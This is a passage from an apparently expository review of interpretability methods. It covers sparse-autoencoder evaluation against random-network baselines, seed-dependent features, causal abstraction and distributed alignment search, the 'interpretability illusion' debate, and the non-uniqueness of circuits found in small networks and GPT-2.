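The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial ones. Each was a 100-dimensional sparse sum of 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted a true direction as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary closely matched it.

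When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. (Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, from coarse to fine.) BatchTopK recovered 3 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. TopK's result shows that the data contained enough information to identify nearly every feature. The other three architectures learned dictionaries that mostly did not match the true features but still reconstructed the activations fairly well.

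In a more realistic version, some features were active in about 6% of samples and others in about 3 per million. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

An SAE that recovers a low percentage of features can still explain most of the variance if it learns the common ones. With frequencies spread like this, the most common 9% of features account for roughly 59% of all the times that any feature is active, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. But such an SAE wouldn't help someone looking for a rare feature, such as one that responds to a dangerous request.

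The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with correlated features. TopK with k = 100 again did best, with an average similarity of 0.825 between true features and their nearest matches. BatchTopK reached only 0.489, with an explained variance of 0.891. *SynthSAEBench* also includes an SAE based on matching pursuit that improves its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features. TopK did not keep its advantage on real language models, though, where its frozen baselines were as competitive as those of the other architectures.

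### Structure in the data and structure in the network

The two studies use different null models, so they test different claims. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs without restriction on randomized transformers, so a score that stays the same does not depend on what the network learned. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and limited what the SAE could learn. If a score stays the same in their experiment, it does not depend on the SAE having found particular directions or activation patterns. The network still has learned mechanisms, and a random dictionary can pick up real information from it, just as a probe can from a random network. A sensible description from a frozen SAE is therefore not strictly a dead-salmon artifact. For example, one frozen baseline had a feature for expressions about future events and deadlines, which Gemma may well represent.

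An SAE could pass one of these checks and fail the other. For instance, token entropy separates trained from random networks, but that does not make it a good test of whether the SAE's dictionary is the right one.

Some researchers reply that SAEs were meant only to describe the structure of activations, and that much of this structure comes from the data. One participant in the online discussion was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. On this view, a "papers" feature in a random network is not an error, because the activations do differ when the word is "papers".

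This is a good defense of the SAE as a description of activations, but it gives up the claim that made SAEs attractive, namely that their features are the units the network computes with. Researchers label individual features, turn them up or down to steer a model, and use them to explain its behavior. For these uses it matters whether a feature comes from training or only reflects the input, and the standard scores do not distinguish the two. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

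### Features that change with the random seed

If an SAE finds the units a network computes with, a second SAE trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than the older ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

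Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but they explained less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892 for TopK).

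The stable features are evidence against a strong version of lazy training, because runs that start from unrelated random directions can arrive at the same feature only if they move toward it.

Unstable features seem to matter less than stable ones. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to concern spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable features.

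Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that some features differ across SAEs because groups of them share a small region of activation space, which different dictionaries can divide up in different ways. They built an artificial case in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs recovered the plane more reliably than the individual directions within it, much as the outputs of the machine that returns (a + b)x determine a + b but not a and b separately.

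The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable features there occupied a smaller region than the stable ones, but it was still the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that this causes every unstable feature.

They also trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, which they call a dead-salmon baseline. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable across a wide range of similarity thresholds, although automated detection scores could still be high. Stability therefore revealed a difference that the descriptions did not. It is a promising addition to the usual scores, but measuring it requires more than one SAE per network.

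Stability scores need a random baseline because large dictionaries contain similar directions by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares every stability score with the score for random dictionaries. In experiments with limited computing power, the similarity between SAEs trained from different seeds was within 1.5% of that baseline, even though their reconstruction error appeared to have stopped improving.

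## Matching algorithms to random networks by intervention

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can find information in a network's activations that the network never uses. Causal alignment addresses this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This is better evidence than a probe's score, but the result depends on how researchers match the algorithm's variables to the activations. If the matching is flexible enough, even a network with random weights can get a perfect score.

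### Swapping one value of an algorithm

The theory behind the method is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). It treats an algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones. In a common test case, the input is four objects and the task is to compute

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄),

which is true if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this has two intermediate variables. L records whether the first pair matches and R whether the second does, and the output is true when L and R agree.

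With (a, a, b, c) as the base input, L is true, R is false and the output is false. With (d, e, f, f) as the source input, L is false, R is true and the output is again false. If the algorithm runs on the base input but L takes its value from the source input, L and R are both false, so the output becomes true.

To test a network, researchers pick a part of it that might hold L, such as a group of neurons in one layer. They run the network on the source input and record that part's activations, then run it on the base input and overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones. If the network now outputs "true", it matches the algorithm. It can't have done so by copying its output for the source input, because that was "false".

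Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the two outputs agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(bᵢ, sᵢ) = A(bᵢ, sᵢ)].

Here A(b, s) is the algorithm's output for base b after a variable takes its value from source s, N(b, s) is the network's output after the matching swap of activations, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. With two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of 50%. Roughly, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the outputs agree for every permitted swap.

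### Learning where the variables are

A network may not keep L and R in separate neurons. Suppose that two neurons hold L + R and L − R, with true counting as 1 and false as 0. The base input above gives (1, 1) and the source gives (1, −1). Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, and swapping the second changes both L and R. But the combinations

(h₁ + h₂)/√2 = √2·L and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = √2·R

separate the variables. Swapping only the first combination sets both to 0, which corresponds to activations of (0, 0), exactly what the network computes when L and R are both false.

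*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for such combinations automatically. DAS multiplies the activation vector h by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects the space without changing distances. Some positions in the new vector z = Wh stand for L, others for R, and the rest are unassigned. After a swap in z, multiplying by the transpose of W converts the result back into activations, and the later layers run as usual.

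At first W is arbitrary. Gradient descent adjusts it, with the network's own weights frozen, to minimize

−Σ log p(yᵢ | bᵢ, swap from sᵢ),

where yᵢ is the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap. In the original DAS, researchers choose in advance how many positions each variable gets. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too.

DAS found perfect alignments for an equality task and for a task about whether one word's meaning implies another's. In the second task, the part of the network that matched the implication variable consisted of smaller parts that held the identities of the two words. A perfect alignment at one level of description therefore doesn't show that the network uses only the variables at that level.

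As with a probe, some of the success may come from the matrix rather than the network, because the matrix is trained on the algorithm's correct answers. An orthogonal matrix can compute little on its own, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map from activations to variables to be linear.

### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction a perfect alignment is nearly always available. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already found that several algorithms can align with one small network. The new theorem concerns any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. If the alignment map can be any invertible function in each layer, a perfect alignment exists under five assumptions:

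- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This holds for text and digital images, but not for inputs that can be any real number.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy this with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the later layers choose it. Large vocabularies can violate this in theory, but seldom seem to in practice.
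- The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly for every input.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. The inputs are countable, so each can have its own code number, and no two inputs share an activation vector, so the code can be computed from the activations. The map writes a version of this code into every position of z. The position assigned to L therefore encodes the whole input, which determines the value of L.

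Suppose the base input has code 17 and the source input has code 42. After the swap, the position for L contains 42 and the other positions contain 17. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the proof can define which activations it maps back to. The proof computes L from input 42 and R from input 17, applies the algorithm's last step, and picks an activation vector that makes the later layers output the result.

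The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Small changes to this vector don't change the answer, so uncountably many vectors would work, and only countably many are already in use. The map can therefore send each mixture to a new vector and stay invertible. Inputs without a swap go through the map and back unchanged, so the network has to solve the task by itself.

In this construction, the map stores both inputs, runs the algorithm on them and picks the result. The later layers only convert the chosen vector into an answer. A researcher who saw the perfect IIA would credit the network with an algorithm that the map had carried out.

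The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that gradient descent could find it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem also doesn't apply to random networks, which fail its last assumption, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

### Flexible maps in practice

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the activations unchanged and searched for the best neurons. The linear map is the orthogonal matrix from DAS. The nonlinear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a stack of invertible layers that becomes more flexible as it gets deeper or wider.

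A network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons reached over 99% accuracy on the equality task after training. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that L and R are easier to find in earlier layers. With a RevNet, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most flexible RevNet reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs.

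These maps didn't fit every algorithm. One candidate copies x₁ into a variable and does everything else in a single step, and all three kinds of map scored about 50% on it. A RevNet trained on 1,000 swaps got over 99% of those swaps right, but one trained on 1.28 million stayed below 55% even on its training data. The activations of all the tested inputs were distinct, so the RevNet's capacity was probably the limit.

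The language-model experiments used a task called indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second person named is the giver, and it answers with the other name. If the variable takes its value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the answer should change to "Kristi".

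Sutter and colleagues tried to align this algorithm with the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task. With a RevNet, however, randomly initialized models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest scored lower after training than before.

An eight-layer RevNet scored nearly perfectly on the largest model at every stage of the model's training, even though the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. Shallower RevNets reached a perfect score later in the model's training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Their scores sometimes exceeded that accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

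A random network can't get every possible swap right. If the source and the base are the same sentence, an invertible map leaves the activations unchanged and the network gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. The score of 100% must therefore come from swaps between different sentences, where the map can produce new activations. For the smallest random model, the training loss stayed flat between roughly steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly, which also suggests that the map was learning the task itself.

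### New names and new vectors

In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, even a RevNet could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410-million-weight model. With the trained model, the RevNet still aligned the algorithm perfectly, and the linear map did so reasonably well.

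The difference makes sense if the map has to learn, name by name, which activations push a random network toward "Kristi" instead of "Juana". The later layers of a random network have no general rule for choosing between two names, so what the map learns for one pair probably won't work for another. A trained model has such a rule, which a map can use with any names.

Testing on new data is the best reply to the claim that flexible maps make causal abstraction meaningless. But it only detects maps that have memorized their examples, not maps that have learned the algorithm. In the equality task, the test inputs were newly drawn vectors, and a RevNet still got over 80% on a random network. It had apparently learned to compare vectors well enough to handle ones it had not seen.

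Restricting the map to linear functions helps more in cases like this. Sutter and colleagues showed this with two algorithms that give the same answers:

- (P and Q) or (Q and S), which stores "P and Q" and "Q and S"
- Q and (P or S), which stores Q and "P or S"

One network was trained to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. With linear maps, that algorithm had a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from that layer on, while the second algorithm reached only about 75%. In another network, trained to use the second algorithm, that algorithm's IIA was perfect and the first's was about 65%. When a RevNet replaced the linear map, the gap almost disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms scored 100% in the second.

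Linear maps thus identified the right algorithm both times. But the test favors linear maps, because the training method placed the variables in individual neurons. A network that learned the task by itself might store the variables in a form that no linear map can separate.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Linear maps can also mislead, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied swaps along a single direction v of length 1. If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, the swap produces

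h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v.

Researchers usually take a successful swap to show that the network stores the variable along v. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can be a mixture of two unrelated directions, which they call disconnected and dormant. Activations along the disconnected direction differ between the two inputs but don't affect the output. Activations along the dormant direction could affect the output, but they are the same for both inputs, so the direction normally plays no part. The swap takes a difference from the disconnected direction and adds part of it to the dormant one.

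Their toy example turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third activation carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the swap leaves the third activation unchanged. No input could produce (3, 2, 1), because the second activation is always 0.

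Transformers have plenty of room for this. Each block contains an MLP that expands the activations into a longer list and then compresses it again. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the longer list has 3,072 numbers and the output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the list have no effect on the output. When one part of a network passes information about a variable to another, Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in any MLP between them.

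On the task with the names, they used DAS to find a direction in one of GPT-2's MLPs that seemed to record the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. They found similar cases when GPT-2 recalled facts. They don't reject the method. They also found a direction for the same position information in the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider misleading directions less likely there.

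### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these cases illusions. Makelov and colleagues had tested a direction by removing its disconnected part and swapping along the remainder. They counted the direction as illusory if most of the effect disappeared.

Wu and colleagues apply this test to (0, 0, 1), the obviously correct direction in the toy example. Part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. A swap using the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

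This counterexample depends on the remainder being much shorter than 1, which weakens the swap. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder to length 1 and say that this would make matters worse, but it does the opposite. After rescaling, the swap produces activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, both directions lose more than half their effect. The toy network can't show whether the test would separate good directions from bad ones in a real network, because it has only one output and all remainders therefore point along the same line.

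The reply's more general argument, which doesn't depend on this example, is that the activations real inputs produce also vary in directions that have no effect on the output. A direction that correctly describes how a variable changes the activations may therefore include some of that variation, and there is no reason to require that it doesn't. On this view, a large disconnected part reflects the network's geometry and doesn't prove a mistake.

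Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. On the task with the names, the directions in the MLPs had an IIA between 0.0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the answers right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much a swap narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which can happen without changing the answer. By comparison, DAS had reached about 85% on a reasoning task with the language model Alpaca, even in tests unlike the training data.

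The objection is strong because nobody who relied on IIA would report a direction that scored 4% as a discovery. But the objection doesn't apply to the toy network, where the misleading swap gives exactly the right answer. A high IIA therefore can't rule out a dormant pathway in principle, though the toy network doesn't show how often dormant pathways produce a high IIA in real language models.

### Which restrictions have evidence behind them

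Both disputes concern which changes to a network may count as evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that the theory has to answer this question and that researchers dispute the usual restriction to linear maps.

The restriction has some empirical support. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores in a nonlinear form. The counterexamples they discuss come from smaller networks, such as recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Other studies have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These patterns need more than one dimension, but they can lie in a linear subspace, which DAS can swap as a whole.

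But that evidence is partly circular, as Sutter and colleagues point out, because researchers have mostly searched for variables with linear tools, which are bound to miss many nonlinear ones. They also admit that they can't formally justify their impression that the results on the names task favor linear representations. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers studying probes ran into the same problem, which control tasks only partly solved.

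Less evidence supports the stricter assumption that each variable has its own neurons. Some neurons track recognizable properties, but many respond to several unrelated ones.

Researchers choose other restrictions for convenience. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as testing whether variables occupy orthogonal subspaces, with another subspace for activity that doesn't affect behavior. The subspaces are orthogonal because DAS uses an orthogonal matrix, which is easy to invert. In the Pythia experiments, Sutter and colleagues simply assigned half of the dimensions to the variable. The depth of a RevNet is also arbitrary, and it affects the result on the random 410-million-weight model.

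*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but in need of further theory alongside it. The paper also objects that an algorithm either is or isn't an abstraction of a network, which makes partly correct explanations hard to assess. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure itself, as it does when a RevNet carries out the algorithm. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines spurious pathways in causal abstraction, including with linear maps, so restricting the maps to linear ones does not settle which pathway a swap uses.

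Researchers can check for some of these problems without settling how networks store information. They can train a new map of the same kind on each of many random networks and compare the IIA scores, as in Méloux and colleagues' significance test. If the random networks score as high as the trained one, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The comparison can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit a trained network, as both logical formulas did when they scored perfectly with a RevNet.

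## When several circuits explain one behavior equally well

Different circuits can fit a network equally well, just as different algorithms can. Researchers usually accept a circuit if it still produces the behavior after they ablate the rest of the network, and several circuits may pass this test. Whether this is a problem depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain, so it helps to state that precisely.

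### Defining an explanation task

Méloux and colleagues define an explanation task by three choices:

- a probability distribution μ over causal queries, which are well-defined questions about the network's behavior, either in normal use or under an intervention
- a set E of admissible explanations, such as all subsets of the network's components
- an error measure D, which compares an explanation's answer to a query with the true answer

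The expected error of an explanation e is

L(e) = Σ μ(q) · D(N(q), S(q)),

where the sum runs over the queries, N(q) is the network's true answer to query q, and S(q) is the answer that follows from e. The estimand is the explanation in E with the smallest expected error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation reaches that minimum, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. For instance, someone might count two sets of directions in activation space as the same explanation if one is a rotation of the other.

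Familiar scores such as IIA fit this definition. IIA equals 1 − L when all swaps between inputs have equal weight and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

Identifiability depends on the task as well as the network, so the same network can have a single best explanation for one set of queries and many equally good ones for another. A unique best explanation can still describe the network poorly, which happens when even the smallest expected error among the admissible explanations E is large.

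### Two pathways and three perfect circuits

Méloux and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is

Y = A or B,

which is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node would be enough to produce it.

The possible circuits are {A, B}, {A}, {B} and the empty circuit. To run a circuit, the researcher holds every node outside it at 0. An intervention on one of those outside nodes then has no effect on the circuit's output. The outputs are:

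| Query | Network | {A, B} | {A} | {B} | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | X | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |

The usual faithfulness test uses only the "no intervention" row, where {A, B}, {A} and {B} all have zero error. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that matches the network in every row, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which are the same size. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie.

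Including the interventions breaks the tie. Suppose that X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that each of the five queries has a weight of 0.2. The error on a query is the share of inputs for which the circuit and the network give different outputs. It is 0.5 if one output is X and the other is always 0 or always 1, and 1 if one is always 0 and the other always 1. The expected errors are then

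- {A, B}: 0
- {A}: 0.2 × (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.2
- {B}: 0.2 × (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.2
- empty: 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.7

With these queries the task is identifiable, and the answer is {A, B}.

Even the two queries that set a node to 0 would have been enough if the researcher had run them on the circuits as well as the network. If the researcher ablated one node at a time in the network alone, the output would be X both times, and they might conclude that neither node matters.

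This calculation treats leaving B out of a circuit as a claim that B has no effect. Someone who presents {A} only as one sufficient pathway makes a weaker claim, which is true. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who have tested only the network's normal behavior report all the tied circuits instead of picking one.

If some admissible explanation answers every query correctly, adding queries can only reduce the number of perfect explanations, so removing queries cannot make a task identifiable. If no explanation is perfect, a selective set of queries can produce a unique best explanation that is wrong. Suppose a researcher considers only single-node circuits and never sets B to 1. With equal weights on the other four queries, {A} has an expected error of 0.125 and {B} has 0.25. B matters just as much as A, but the only sign of a problem is that {A}'s error is not zero.

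### Underspecification and overdetermination

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two reasons why several explanations can work equally well. One is underspecification, which means that many different models fit the same observations. The machine that returns (a + b)x is an example, because countless pairs of a and b produce the same outputs. They consider underspecification the main problem for methods that only observe a network, such as probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. The usual remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for instance by limiting a probe's capacity.

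Overdetermination means that each of several causes is enough on its own to produce an effect, as A and B are in the two-pathway network. It mainly affects methods that intervene, such as ablation and circuit discovery. The remedy is to ask more questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

The division is not strict. Sutter and colleagues' method uses interventions, yet the remedy that helped was restricting its flexible maps to linear ones.

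Setting one node at a time doesn't always separate the candidates either. Suppose four nodes copy X and the output is 1 when at least two of them are 1. Changing a single node never changes the network's output, because the other three still decide it. Five circuits pass every single-node test: the full set and each set of three nodes. Ruling out a three-node circuit requires intervening on at least two nodes at once, for example by setting the node it leaves out and one of its own nodes to 1 when X is 0.

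The number of combinations grows quickly. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. These heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that in large networks, where redundancy may depend on the input, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

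### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier paper by Méloux, Portet, Peyrard and a fourth researcher, measured how often such ties occur in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each of these circuits as a sequence of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activations above 0.3 count as 1, the neuron computes "or". If only activations above 0.7 count as 1, it computes "and". Both readings fit the activations, and each allows different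 readings of the next layer. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms fit the network, with 159 perfect alignments in total across the two.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. The interpretation counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

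Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The decline was significant up to four gates but not beyond. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate its circuits, so they separated the last few layers, which contain only ten neurons, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209. This condition is easy to meet because the complete set of earlier layers counts as a circuit under the paper's definition. But circuits built this way keep almost the entire network and differ only in the last ten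 neurons, so we can infer little from this count about sparse circuits in large networks.

An appendix briefly reports, without giving counts, that untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had multiple explanations, so the ties do not depend on training. These explanations are not dead-salmon artifacts in the strict sense, because an untrained network that computes XOR does contain a mechanism for XOR.

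### How many of them are real alternatives

The paper calls most of these explanations incompatible, but its published examples suggest that many are nearly the same. One appendix lists every algorithm that aligned perfectly with another XOR network. Of 56 candidate formulas, four did. With P and Q as the inputs, two of them are

- not (P and Q), and (P or Q)
- not ((P and Q) or not (P or Q))

Two of the four formulas can be converted into each other by a basic law of logic, and their listed alignments use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas combine the XOR result with "P or Q" again, which changes nothing. All four therefore express the same idea, "at least one but not both". Together they have 12 alignments, which, apart from these differences, vary only in which of several interchangeable neurons holds a value.

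The circuit interpretations contain similar duplicates. The appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and four interpretations share each of six sets of thresholds. With the same thresholds, a given neuron has the same value, 0 or 1, on a given input, so the four interpretations can differ only in how they label the gates for combinations of values that never occur.

For example, one neuron receives "not both" and "neither" from the previous layer. Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so "not both or neither" always has the same value as "not both". Some interpretations label this neuron an "or" gate, and others label it a copy of its first input. An "or" gate and a copy would give different outputs only if someone forced "neither" to be true and "not both" to be false.

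In three of the six sets of thresholds, one neuron in the first layer stands for "not both" and its neighbor for "neither". In the other three, the roles are reversed. The thresholds suggest that each of these neurons has three levels of activation, depending on how many inputs are 1, so it carries both pieces of information. The admissible explanations allow each neuron only two values, so the question of which one it computes may have no answer.

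Redundant parts also increase the number of circuits. The paper does not describe removing perfect circuits that contain a smaller perfect circuit. If ten nodes all copied X and the output were 1 whenever any of them was 1, there would be 1,023 perfect circuits, but only the ten single-node circuits would have no superfluous parts. The large totals therefore overstate the number of distinct explanations. Removing the redundant circuits is still unlikely to leave just one, because the paper reports that simplicity could not single out one explanation in its experiments.

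### Two circuits in GPT-2 with little overlap

Language models have too many possible circuits to list, but researchers can look for a second circuit that avoids the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this with GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the task with the names that Sutter and colleagues used. Their circuits consist of edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. The search learns a score for every edge and selects a small set that solves the task with all other edges set to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeat the search with the added penalty

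(λ / n) Σ σ(s),

where n is the number of edges in the network, the sum runs over the edges of the existing circuit, s is an edge's score, σ(s) is roughly its probability of selection, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2, one with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges that appear in either one. Two random selections of these sizes from the roughly 32,500 edges in the analysis would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap between two successful circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

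When Chen and colleagues removed the 1,158-edge circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges were still there. The two circuits are therefore not independent pathways like A and B in the small network, where the output stays correct if either node fails. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the thousands of other edges left in the model interfere. The search also favored circuits whose removal breaks the task.

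Other results suggest that shared edges matter. In 20 searches that penalized overlap, the circuits averaged 929 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chance alone would almost never put even one edge in all 20 circuits, although Chen and colleagues take the small intersection as evidence that there is no common core. The 11 edges by themselves had an accuracy above 90%. Three edges, which run from the input through an early MLP and one attention head to the output, had an accuracy of 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues prohibited these three edges, the search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

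They reply that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two reduced it to about 31%. They also split the task by whether the giver's name comes first or second in the opening phrase, and for each word order they found sparse, accurate circuits without the three edges. This rules out a core that every circuit needs for every version of the task, but a circuit that handles only one word order is not an alternative explanation of how GPT-2 handles both.

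The low overlap also depends on the error measure. With Edge Pruning, another search method, the two least similar circuits for this task overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to favor the right name, and by 34.0% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter criterion produced larger circuits, but the overlap expected by chance was still below 1%. More circuits can tie under the looser criterion because they may differ in everything they output besides the right answer.

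### Backups that appear after an ablation

Earlier researchers had found redundancy that appears only after ablation. Chen and colleagues cite work on GPT-2 in which certain attention heads stayed largely inactive until the researchers ablated the heads that normally supply the name. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated an important attention head or layer, other components took over its function. They called this self-repair the hydra effect. A component can therefore look unimportant in an ablation experiment even though it normally performs the function.

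Méloux and colleagues count the hydra effect as overdetermination, but a backup that is normally inactive differs from a second pathway that is always active. In the two-pathway network, B contributes to the output on every run, so a circuit that leaves it out is incomplete. A circuit that leaves out an inactive backup can still describe normal operation correctly, and would be wrong only about what happens after damage.

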